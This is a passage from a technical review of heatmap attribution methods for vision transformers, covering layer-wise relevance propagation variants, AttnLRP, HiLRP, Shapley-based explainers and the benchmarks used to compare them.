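Eshghi and colleagues raise the general objection that a gradient measures local sensitivity and can vanish or saturate. Suppose a score rises with the evidence from a dog's two ears but stops rising once one ear is clearly visible. Removing either ear alone leaves the score unchanged, so both gradients are near zero, although removing both ears would sharply lower the score. Taking the gradient before the softmax avoids one common source of saturation, but not this one. Cheng and colleagues describe methods that integrate the gradient for each attention head before multiplying it by the attention. Averaging gradients along a path from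 zero attention to the actual weights would capture the ears' effect, but it takes many backward passes instead of one.

Averaging heads can also make their values cancel. Cheng and colleagues show an image in which six of GradToken's twelve heads gave a dog negative values, which made the plain average over the dog negative. Applying the ReLU to each head before averaging raised the mean IoU from 51.3 to 68.2. This fix suits GradToken, whose values measure similarity to a direction. It is more questionable for gradient-times-attention products, because the model adds the outputs of its heads, so positive and negative contributions to the same score do offset each other. BiCAM keeps the signs when it adds its heads and still localizes about as well as AGCAM, so cancellation does not always spoil a map.

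A third objection is that value vectors and MLPs enter only through the gradient. This loses little for value vectors, because the head's output is linear in the attention weights and the gradient contains $\mathbf{v}_j$ exactly. It loses more for the MLPs, because the gradient replaces each one with its slope at the current input, and the matrix $R$ is computed as if each MLP passed every token through unchanged. Chefer and colleagues still recommend this simpler rule because their earlier method, which does propagate relevance through the MLPs, came within 0.7 points of it on all four patch-removal scores on ViT-Base.

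## Propagating relevance backwards through a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through every layer of the network, including the MLPs that the generic rule skips. It splits the score of one class among the inputs of the last layer, then splits each share among the inputs of the layer below, and so on down to the patches or pixels. A unit's share is its relevance. If every split preserves the total, the heatmap sums to the class score, a property called conservation.

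### How one layer splits its relevance

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to work out how much single pixels contribute to an image classifier's prediction. Their basic rule covers linear layers, where output $j$ is the sum $z_j=\sum_i x_i w_{ij}$. Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to that sum:

$$r_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,r_j .$$

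The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and gives the formula its name, the ε-rule. Suppose a unit has inputs of 2 and 1 with weights 3 and −1. The inputs contribute 6 and −1 to an output of 5. If that output has a relevance of 10, the inputs receive 12 and −2, which add up to 10. An activation function such as GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, has one input per output, so it passes its relevance on unchanged.

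In a network made only of linear layers, an input's relevance equals the drop in the score when that input is set to zero (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*). A variant for ReLU networks, the $z^+$-rule, ignores negative contributions, so it would give all 10 units to the first input.

### Where a transformer breaks the older rules

For an operation $f$ that is not linear, LRP can use slopes in place of weights:

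$$r_i=\sum_j x_i\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{r_j}{f_j} .$$

On a linear layer this is the ε-rule without the $\varepsilon$. On several parts of a transformer it loses relevance or inflates it.

Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. With a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, the output is 2. If the output's relevance is also 2, the propagation formula gives 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, doubling the total. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, prove that matrix products do not conserve relevance in general.

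The softmax causes a different problem because part of its output can't be attributed to its input. When all raw scores are zero, it still gives each of 197 tokens a weight of 1/197. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) report in *AttnLRP* that most earlier ways of passing all the relevance back through the softmax can be numerically unstable.

Layer normalization removes a token's scale. The token (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (1, −1). The token (6, 2) becomes (1, −1) too. Because scaling a token doesn't change the output, the shares that the formula assigns to its coordinates sum to zero. Real implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, but more than 99% of the relevance still disappears, a result that Achtibat and colleagues credit to Ali and colleagues.

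Residual additions conserve total relevance, but they can split it into very large shares. If the two branches hold 101 and −100, their sum is 1, so a relevance of 1 splits into 101 and −100. The values passed to the layers below are then about a hundred times larger in magnitude than the score being divided.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early application of LRP to transformers, used it on text models to find which attention heads mattered. The propagation stopped at the heads, since finding the important ones did not require a map of the input.

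### Relevance multiplied by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf's 2020 method is the predecessor of their generic rule. For a ViT-B/16 it works as follows:

1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and every other class 0, then propagate relevance back through all the layers. In linear layers, keep only the non-negative contributions, because GELU outputs can have either sign.
2. At each residual addition and matrix product, compute the relevance of both inputs and normalize the two results so that together they match the relevance of the output.
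3. In each block, store the relevance $r^{(\ell,h)}$ of every entry of every attention map. A separate backward pass supplies the gradient of the class score for the same entries.
4. Multiply relevance and gradient entry by entry, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix.
5. Multiply the twelve resulting matrices, with the last block on the left. The class token's row, without its first entry, is the heatmap.

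In symbols, steps 4 and 5 are

$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}}\odot r^{(\ell,h)}\Big)^{+},\qquad C=(I+\tilde{A}^{(12)})\cdots(I+\tilde{A}^{(1)}) .$$

Multiplying by $I+\tilde{A}$ is the same as the generic rule's update, $R\leftarrow R+\tilde{A}R$. This later rule differs only in using the attention weight in place of the relevance, which makes steps 1 and 2 unnecessary.

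The normalization in step 2 has a sensible effect on matrix products, where both factors start with the full relevance and each is halved. Its effect on residual additions is odder. In the example with branches of 101 and −100, the normalized values are about 0.502 and 0.498. These are small and add up to 1, but the branch that lowered the output gets nearly half the credit for it.

The relevance scores add up to 1 in every layer, but the finished heatmap does not divide the class score among the patches, because multiplying by the gradient, setting negative values to zero and multiplying across blocks all change the total. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the product of gradient and relevance approximates a mean squared relevance, which is not a share of the output in LRP's sense. The map therefore ranks patches, as the generic rule's map does.

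Here too, the gradient makes the map class-specific. Chefer and colleagues found that ordinary LRP gave nearly the same map whichever class it was explaining. In their patch-removal test, it scored 41.94 for the predicted class and 41.93 for the true class, while their own method improved from 17.03 to 16.04 (lower is better). In an ablation on images with object masks, the mean IoU fell only slightly, from 61.95 for the full method to 59.88 with the attention weights in place of the gradient and 59.93 with only the last block. It fell to 39.06 with only a block near the input, so most of the useful signal was in the late blocks.

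### The criticism of Deep Taylor Decomposition

Chefer and colleagues base their relevance scores on Deep Taylor Decomposition, which derives LRP's rules from Taylor's theorem. It approximates a unit's relevance by a straight line around a nearby reference input, the root point, where that relevance is zero. Each input's share is then the slope multiplied by its distance from the root point. Different root points produce different rules, including the $z^+$-rule.

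Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined this argument for ReLU networks, which are exactly linear within small regions of the input space. If the root points stay fixed as the input moves slightly, the procedure reduces to multiplying the gradient by the difference between the input and the root point. With a root point of zero, this is gradient times input, the noisy method that the theory was supposed to improve on. If the root points move with the input, the result also depends on how fast they move, and the user can choose that rate to produce any heatmap.

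The theorem also requires the root point to lie in the same linear region as the input, but LRP's rules don't ensure this. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network. For one common rule, only 38.70% of the root points had the same gradient as their inputs, which is necessary for sharing a region. In 13.85% of cases, the root point produced the same network output as the input, so the difference between the two could not explain that output. The network had three layers of ten units, but larger networks are unlikely to do better because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

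The proofs do not directly cover a ViT, because it contains GELU, softmax and products of activations. However, Sixt and Landgraf show that with smooth activation functions, each additional layer adds higher-order derivatives, which the first-order formula in the 2020 method omits. The method's relevance scores therefore still lack the theoretical backing that Chefer and colleagues cite.

Sixt and others showed in 2020 that some LRP rules give almost the same heatmap after the network's last layer is randomized. These rules multiply only by non-negative matrices, and a long product of such matrices converges to a single fixed pattern. Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method uses a rule like this for linear layers, which may explain why relevance alone barely changed with the class. The final heatmap is less affected because it also uses gradients, which depend on the class and the later layers,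 and because the relevance in the late blocks has passed through few layers. They call their approach mechanistic and evaluate it on benchmarks, so the criticism doesn't invalidate their test results, but it removes a reason to trust the method beyond them.

### AttnLRP

AttnLRP returns to LRP's original aim of a map that splits the score, and supplies a rule for each operation that the older ones mishandled. Linear layers keep the ε-rule and activation functions pass relevance on unchanged. Layer normalization does the same in its dividing step, because the rule treats the standard deviation as a constant. For a product of several factors, each factor gets an equal share. Applied to the output $O=AV$ of an attention head, this gives

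$$r_{A_{ji}}=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,r_{O_{jp}},\qquad r_{V_{ip}}=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,r_{O_{jp}},$$

leaving out the small $\varepsilon$. Suppose a class token attends to two patches, each with a single value, and the head's output of 2 has a relevance of 2:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Value | 3 | −2 | |
| Weight times value | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
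| Relevance of the weight | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Relevance of the value | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1 |

The two bottom rows add up to 2, so the product conserves relevance. The weights' half then goes back through the softmax to the raw scores $s_i$, for which AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the current scores:

$$r_{s_i}=s_i\Big(r_{A_i}-A_i\sum_k r_{A_k}\Big).$$

Raw scores of 1.39 and 0 produce the weights 0.8 and 0.2. The scores' relevances are 1.39 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.55 and 0. The remaining 0.45 goes to a constant term, the part of the softmax output that comes from no input. Achtibat and colleagues count that share as preserved, so the total is still 1 + 0.55 + 0.45 = 2, but a heatmap cannot show the 0.45 because the constant belongs to no patch. The raw scores are products of queries and keys, which each receive half of the 0.55. A patch can therefore receive relevance through its key,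 for attracting attention, as well as through its value, for its content.

Adding a constant to every raw score changes the relevances given by the softmax rule, just as it changes the output of AGCAM's sigmoid, but it doesn't change the prediction. If both raw scores in the example rise by 1, their relevances change from 0.55 and 0 to 0.95 and −0.40. The sum stays the same, but the second patch's raw score now appears to count against the class.

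AttnLRP also relies on Deep Taylor Decomposition, and it chooses the reference point separately for each operation, using the current input for the softmax and zero for normalization. Sixt and Landgraf object to this freedom to choose, so the rules need support from tests.

For ViTs, Achtibat and colleagues replace the ε-rule in linear layers with the γ-rule, which multiplies positive weights by $1+\gamma$ before splitting the relevance. For example, if a unit has positive inputs that contribute 5 and −4, the ε-rule splits a relevance of 1 into shares of 5 and −4. With $\gamma=0.25$, the contributions become 6.25 and −4, and the shares shrink to 2.78 and −1.78. This reduces the noise from large opposing shares but favours evidence for the class. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, and also gives a relevance for every neuron in the network.

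### Letting relevance flow only through the values

Ali and colleagues had proposed a simpler repair in 2022, conservative propagation (CP-LRP), which treats the attention weights and the normalization denominators as constants. All the relevance of an attention step then goes to the values, which would receive 2.4 and −0.4 in the example, and none goes to the queries and keys. This avoids the softmax, but it also gives a patch no relevance for attracting attention. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the early code also left out the MLP blocks.

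Achtibat and colleagues compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP on ViT-B/16 by the area between each method's patch-removal curves, where higher is better. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with its original ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule, and AttnLRP scored 6.19. On this model, nearly all of the gain came from the γ-rule for linear layers, and propagating through the softmax added little.

You et al. tested whether the softmax rule makes relevances worse. On the text model BERT, they removed one word at a time, recorded the change in the score, and correlated these changes with each method's relevances. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, but on full-length reviews the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Switching off the softmax rule helped most in the middle and later layers. They suggest that when raw scores are large but similar, the local slope of the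 softmax gives little information about the effect of removing a word. When they removed many words in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short texts and CP-LRP did better on the long ones. These results come from language models, and no equivalent test settles the question for ViTs.

### Position vectors and rebalanced gradients

At the input of a ViT, the addition rule splits relevance between each patch and its position vector. If one coordinate of a token is the sum of 0.6 from the patch and 1.4 from its position, 70% of that coordinate's relevance goes to the position. This share doesn't correspond to any pixel, so a pixel-level heatmap omits it, while a token-level heatmap mixes it with the patch's share. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that attributing relevance to positions is the ingredient missing from earlier work on transformers. This matters when location is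 itself evidence, as in scans that always show an organ on the same side.

Users can apply many of these rules by editing the backward pass of an ordinary gradient computation. Gradient times input counts a product twice, so halving the gradient at the product restores the total. Blocking the gradient through the softmax and the normalization denominator gives CP-LRP. For ViTs, LibraGrad cuts or rescales paths in the backward pass to rebalance the gradients, without changing the forward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) automatically applies LRP rules to the graph of elementary operations that software such as PyTorch records for computing gradients, so users don't need to write a rule for each type of module.

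### HiLRP and hierarchical models

The rules so far assume a plain ViT, whose token grid never changes. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) extends them to hierarchical designs such as Swin. It sorts the operations in these models into four types: linear maps, products of two activations, normalizations and gates, and reindexing, which only moves numbers around. Each type has one rule that conserves relevance, and applying these rules in sequence conserves it too, so extending the method to a new model mostly means identifying the type of each operation.

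In patch merging, Swin joins the vectors of four neighbouring tokens and then applies a linear map. Joining only reindexes the values, so relevance passes back through it exactly. HiLRP's derivation uses the $z^+$-rule for the linear map. For example, if the four tokens contribute 3, 2, 1 and 0 to a merged channel with relevance 12, they receive 6, 4, 2 and 0. The deployed code instead uses the γ-rule with $\gamma=0.25$.

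For attention, Nishankar and colleagues chose CP-LRP over AttnLRP's softmax rule. In their ablation, the softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for CP-LRP. The softmax rule localized better on ViT-B, but they gave that up to get a map closer to a true split of the score.

They also measured how much of the class score reached the pixels in five models, where 1 is exact. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention, EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a linear product, and MaxViT alternates local and global attention. The comparison is AttnLRP without the added rules, and the Pointing Game scores are in brackets:

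| Model | AttnLRP without added rules | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 (0.98) | 0.77 (0.96) |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 (0.80) | 0.38 (0.98) |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 (0.84) | 0.13 (0.96) |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 (0.93) | 0.35 (0.97) |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 (0.89) | 0.16 (0.96) |

The zeros come from normalization layers without a rule, because their scale invariance cancels the relevance. The failure is easy to miss because a map whose values sum to zero still has a highest point, which usually lay on the object. HiLRP's code therefore stops with an error if any normalization layer runs without its rule.

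HiLRP's own sums are far from 1, although Nishankar and colleagues describe the method as valid on all five models. They claim exact conservation only between tokens, and attribute the shortfall at the pixels to the γ-rule in the patch embedding and the convolutional first layers. On EfficientViT-B1 the pixel map accounts for 13% of the score, so it is at best a partial breakdown of the prediction. On EfficientViT-B2 the total also depends on $\gamma$, whose value the theory does not determine. MobileViT-v2 falls outside the four types, partly because one of its normalizations averages over the whole image. HiLRP scored 0.86 on the Pointing Game with that model, its lowest score on any hierarchical or hybrid model in the benchmark.

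### What conservation guarantees

A conserved map has the same units as the class score. If the raw map for "Egyptian cat" adds up to 9 and the one for "remote control" to 3, a reader can compare their strength, unless each has been rescaled to the full colour range. The sum is also a check on the code, because a total of zero or three times the score means a rule is missing.

Conserving the total relevance does not determine where it goes. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples of maps that conserve the total but explain nothing. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels of every image, and the other puts all of it on the first pixel.

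When inputs multiply each other, conservation conflicts with the effect of removing them. You et al. use the function $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, whose output is 24. Setting any one input to zero removes the whole 24, so the three effects add up to 72, and no split of 24 can match them.

Equal splitting also makes the relevance scores depend on how the multiplications are grouped. Computing the product as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12, whereas $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6. You et al. built two small digit classifiers that had the same weights and identical outputs and differed only in this grouping, and their AttnLRP maps correlated at 0.79. The classifiers had no softmax. In a standard ViT, the softmax sits between the two products and prevents the regrouping, so the experiment does not measure how large the effect is there.

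## Testing heatmap methods against each other on vision transformers

Many comparisons of heatmap methods on plain ViTs use two tests that Chefer and colleagues ran together in December 2020. One masks pixels in the order a heatmap ranks them and tracks the model's accuracy. The other compares the heatmap with object masks. Later papers reuse both tests but change the backbone, the images or the masking method, so scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

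### The 2020 tests and their scores

For the removal test, Chefer and colleagues made heatmaps for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, using a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches. They masked a growing share of each image's pixels, from 10% to 90%, and measured how often the model still chose the right class. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of pixels masked. They ran the test twice, once masking the pixels the heatmap ranked most important first and once masking the least important first.

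The localization test uses ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 images with object masks across 445 categories. For pixel accuracy and mean IoU, a pixel counts as part of the object if its heatmap value exceeds the map's mean. Mean average precision (mAP) uses the raw values, without a threshold.

The scores below are percentages for heatmaps of the predicted class. The gap is the least-important-first area minus the most-important-first area. For a random ranking, the two areas are equal on average, so the expected gap is zero.

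| Method | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) | Gap | Pixel accuracy | mAP | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance times gradient (2020) | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 30.85 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Raw attention, last block | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
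| "Grad-CAM" | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.46 | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.55 | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |

Partial LRP stops at the last attention map instead of continuing to the pixels. Full LRP ranked pixels hardly better than chance. The 2020 method scored best on every measure, although rollout came within about one point of it when the least important pixels were removed first. Rollout produces the same heatmap for every class, but ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, so this rarely lowers its score.

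When Chefer and colleagues computed heatmaps for the true class instead of the predicted one, the gap rose from 37.13 to 39.00 for their own method and from 7.46 to 8.46 for Grad-CAM. Their generic rule did about as well on removal, so the results in the top row roughly apply to both of their methods.

### What the Grad-CAM row measured

For the Grad-CAM row, Chefer and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the class token's row of the last block's attention matrix, treating the twelve heads as twelve channels. This version scored below raw attention, which uses no gradient. The result doesn't show that Grad-CAM fails on transformers in general, because pytorch-grad-cam uses different features, the patch tokens reshaped into a grid. Chefer and colleagues ruled out the last block's output because the gradients for its patch tokens are zero, and they call the attention version the best way they found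 to apply Grad-CAM. They give no score for the normalized tokens that enter the last attention step, where the gradients are not zero.

A weakness of the attention version is that it gives each head a single weight by averaging the head's gradient over all 196 patches, although the gradient at a patch depends on that patch's own value vector. Chefer and colleagues' ablation suggests how much this averaging harms the heatmaps. They used only the last block but multiplied each attention entry's relevance by its own gradient, and reached a mean IoU of 59.93, against 40.82 for Grad-CAM on the same block. Their removal areas were 18.01 and 52.43, against 34.06 and 41.52 for Grad-CAM. Their calculation also uses relevance where Grad-CAM uses the attention weight, but the generic rule's similar scores suggest that this difference matters less.

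Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, tested both versions of Grad-CAM in one setup. They used 1,000 images each from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The scores are the areas under insertion and deletion curves, with patches in place of pixels:

| Ranking | ImageNette insertion (higher is better) | ImageNette deletion (lower is better) | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
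|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on normalized tokens | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Grad-CAM on class-token attention | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.843 | 0.835 |
| Random | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

On the X-rays, the token version clearly beat a random ranking, and the attention version did not. On ImageNette, both were worse than random on insertion and at most slightly better on deletion. The 2020 score therefore does not show how well Grad-CAM works on token features, but switching to them does not reliably make it work well either. Covert and colleagues tested only the last block, and other layers might do better.

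Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, reused the 2020 implementation and its label, so their low score for Grad-CAM is also for the attention version. A paper that cites the 2020 result as evidence against Grad-CAM should state which of the two versions it means.

### Reruns with newer methods

Su and Luo published a rerun with BiCAM and AGCAM in March 2026, using a ViT-B/16. They removed the 196 patches one at a time by setting them to zero. In their table, "LRP" refers to the 2020 relevance method, not the original LRP. The first three columns of scores are for ImageNet, and the last two give the gap on images with two classes from Pascal VOC and COCO:

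| Method | Least important first | Most important first | Gap | Gap, VOC | Gap, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.4739 | 0.2053 | 0.2685 | 0.1481 | 0.1805 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.5140 | 0.1736 | 0.3404 | 0.4030 | 0.3980 |
| AGCAM | 0.5298 | 0.1607 | 0.3691 | 0.4270 | 0.4141 |
| BiCAM | 0.5478 | 0.1654 | 0.3824 | 0.4626 | 0.4410 |

BiCAM had the widest gap on all three datasets. On ImageNet, AGCAM did better when the most important patches were removed first, so someone who wants to find only those few patches might prefer it. BiCAM's advantage on ImageNet comes from how it ranks the least important patches, probably because it keeps negative values and can rank a patch that counts against the class below one that plays no part. AGCAM sets negative values to zero. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM is small, at 0.013, but Su and Luo chose BiCAM's settings on VOC, so they did not tune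 them to the ImageNet images.

Rollout fell much further behind BiCAM on the two-class images. Its gap was 70% of BiCAM's on ImageNet but only 32% on VOC and 41% on COCO. This is expected, because Rollout returns the same map whichever of the two objects the user asks about.

The localization results changed more between 2020 and 2026 than the removal results did. In 2020, relevance times gradient had a higher mean IoU than rollout, 61.95% to 55.42%. In Su and Luo's 2026 ImageNet test, rollout scored higher, 36.0% to 20.3%, while AGCAM scored 52.1% and BiCAM 54.2%. The two tests used different annotations and different thresholds. The 2020 threshold was the map's mean, and the 2026 threshold was half the maximum after rescaling. Suppose three object patches have values of 1, 0.4 and 0.4 and three background patches have 0. The mean is 0.3, so the 2020 threshold marks the whole object, while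 the 2026 threshold marks only one patch and the IoU falls from 100% to 33%. The relevance map showed a similar pattern in the 2026 test, where 91% of the area it marked belonged to the object but it covered only 22% of the object. A map with a few sharp peaks may therefore be faithful and still score poorly under a fixed threshold.

The published scores of three other methods should go in separate columns. LeGrad scored 54.5 when the least important regions were removed first, but on the larger ViT-L/14. AttnLRP's 6.19 is the area between two removal curves, on a different scale. GradToken's mean IoU of 68.2 comes from ImageNet-Segmentation, but it is comparable with the 61.95 from 2020 only if the backbone and threshold are also the same.

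### The salience-guided coefficient

Wu and colleagues object that the usual removal tests are cumulative. By the time the least important tenth of the image goes, the other nine tenths have already gone, so the test never measures what that last tenth does alone. The tests also ignore how large the heatmap's values are. Their alternative, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), works as follows:

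1. Sort the pixels by heatmap value and split them into $K$ groups of equal size. The salience $s(G_i)$ of a group is the sum of its values.
2. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaving the rest intact, and record the drop in the predicted class's probability.
3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with more salience causes at least as large a drop, add the difference in salience to the total. Otherwise subtract it.
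4. Divide the total by the sum of all the absolute differences.

The coefficient lies between −1 and 1. Suppose three groups have saliences of 6, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group has the highest salience and causes the largest drop, so its salience differences from the other two, 3 and 5, are added. The second group causes a smaller drop than the third despite its higher salience, so their difference of 2 is subtracted. The coefficient is (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A random heatmap has an expected coefficient of zero because each comparison is as likely to fail as to hold.

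Wu and colleagues scored ten methods on ImageNet and averaged the results over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rule (2021) | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Relevance times gradient (2020) | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| AttCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
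| Grad-CAM on class-token attention | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

AttCAT weights token features by gradients and attention. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Adding gradients improved the scores of attention-based methods more than combining layers did. With ten groups, raw attention from the last block scored 0.184 and attention combined over all layers scored 0.245. Adding gradients raised these scores to 0.378 and 0.456, respectively.

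The ranking depends on $K$. AttCAT is sixth with five groups and second with twenty, almost level with the generic rule. Most scores fall as the groups get smaller, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the methods struggle with finer distinctions. Smaller groups also cause smaller drops, which are harder to distinguish from noise.

Rescaling a heatmap to 0–1 does not change its coefficient, but squaring its values does, even though the patches stay in the same order. The coefficient also ignores how far apart two drops in probability are, so a group of patches that lowers the probability by 0.30 beats one that lowers it by 0.29 just as completely as it beats one that has no effect. It is therefore a weighted check of ordering, unlike Faithfulness Correlation, which tests whether heatmap values are proportional to effects.

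On single images, SaCo's rank correlation with four older removal measures was 0.18 to 0.22, while those measures correlated at 0.48 with one another. Wu and colleagues conclude that SaCo captures something the others miss. But a noisy measure would also correlate weakly with the others, so the correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Shapley values and other methods that remove patches themselves

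Some methods build the heatmap from the effects of removing patches, instead of using removal only to test heatmaps. The simplest, leave-one-out, measures how far the class probability falls when one patch is removed. Like a gradient, it misses evidence duplicated across two patches, such as a dog's two ears.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by adding a patch to every possible subset of the other patches and averaging the gains. With $v(S)$ for the class probability when the model receives only the patches in $S$, and $d$ for the number of patches, patch $i$ gets

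$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

If either ear alone raises the probability from 0 to 1, each ear adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. The values of all the patches add up to the model's output for the full image minus its output for no patches. But 196 patches have $2^{196}$ subsets, so the values have to be estimated from samples. Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP, a common way to do this, needs more than 100,000 model evaluations per image to converge on a ViT.

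Their method, ViT Shapley, moves this cost into training. They first fine-tune a copy of the classifier on images with random patches missing, so that its predictions stay close to those of the original for the full image. Then they train a second ViT, the explainer, to output one value per patch and class. For each training image they draw random subsets and minimize

$$\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,$$

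with subset probabilities chosen so that the exact Shapley values give the lowest possible loss. To make the values add up correctly, they spread any discrepancy evenly over the patches. No exact Shapley values are necessary for training. Covert and colleagues prove that the loss puts an upper limit on the average error, but they can't compute the limit because it depends on the loss of the exact values, which nobody knows.

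Training the explainer took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA on two graphics cards. After that, a heatmap needs one forward pass, and its accuracy matches about 120,000 KernelSHAP evaluations. The comparison below uses the same images and measures as the test of the two Grad-CAM versions:

| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
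| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 |
| Rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 |
| Random | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

ViT Shapley's advantage is largest on deletion. It also did best at explaining the nine incorrect ImageNette classes for each image. Inserting the patches it ranked highest for such a class gave an area under the curve of 0.093, compared with 0.023 for RISE, 0.021 for Grad-CAM, 0.005 for a random ranking and 0.004 for relevance propagation.

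These results partly reflect the design of the test. The explainer learns to predict how the fine-tuned classifier responds to missing patches, and the main test measures that response on the same classifier. Covert and colleagues therefore repeated an accuracy test with a separately trained evaluator, and ViT Shapley stayed ahead. Strictly, the heatmap explains the fine-tuned classifier, which resembles the original but is not the same network.

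Su and Luo left ViT Shapley out of their ImageNet comparison because its explainer did not scale to 1,000 classes. The faithfulness of 0.294 that they cite for it comes from the ten-class ImageNette and equals Covert and colleagues' insertion area minus their deletion area (0.985 − 0.691). It is not comparable with BiCAM's 0.382, because the ten-class classifier keeps an average probability of 0.951 even when patches are removed in random order, which leaves little room for a wide gap between the two areas.

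ViT-CX, from 2022, needs no second network. It turns the channels of the patch embeddings into masks, much as Score-CAM does with convolutional feature maps, and groups similar masks to reduce their number. It then runs the classifier once on each masked image and adds up the masks, weighted by the class scores. RISE uses random masks instead, and Covert and colleagues ran it with 2,000 per image.

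Searching directly for the best order of regions takes the most computation. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, report that search methods perform best on insertion and deletion, including on the image encoder of CLIP. A greedy search tries every remaining region at each step and keeps the one that raises the score most. With 64 regions this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes, and with 196 single patches it would take 19,306. In a faster version, PhaseWin, the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of regions. Gu and colleagues start either search from a promising small set of regions, because a greedy search can miss regions that help only in combination.

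Greedy search optimizes nearly the same quantity that insertion measures, so a high insertion score shows that the search succeeded. The model may not use the chosen regions on the intact photograph, because it may behave differently when most of the image is missing.

### What a masked image can prove

When the class score drops after pixels are removed, the model may have lost evidence, or the masked image may be so unlike its training images that the prediction breaks down. In one example, Wu and colleagues removed pixels from a photograph of a linnet, a small finch, 10% at a time, following three heatmaps, one of which was random noise. For all three, the model's confidence had dropped by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone, so the standard measure rated them all highly. In their larger experiments, random heatmaps sometimes beat the 2020 relevance method on the older measures.

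This result is hard to reconcile with the 2020 table, where the areas for removing the most important pixels first ranged from 17 to 42. The difference may be partly because Wu and colleagues assign random values to single pixels. Removing a random 10% of pixels alters about 26 pixels in every 16 by 16 patch, so every token is affected, whereas removing 10% of whole patches leaves the other 90% of tokens untouched. Scattered changes could make the model fail quickly, whatever the pixels contained.

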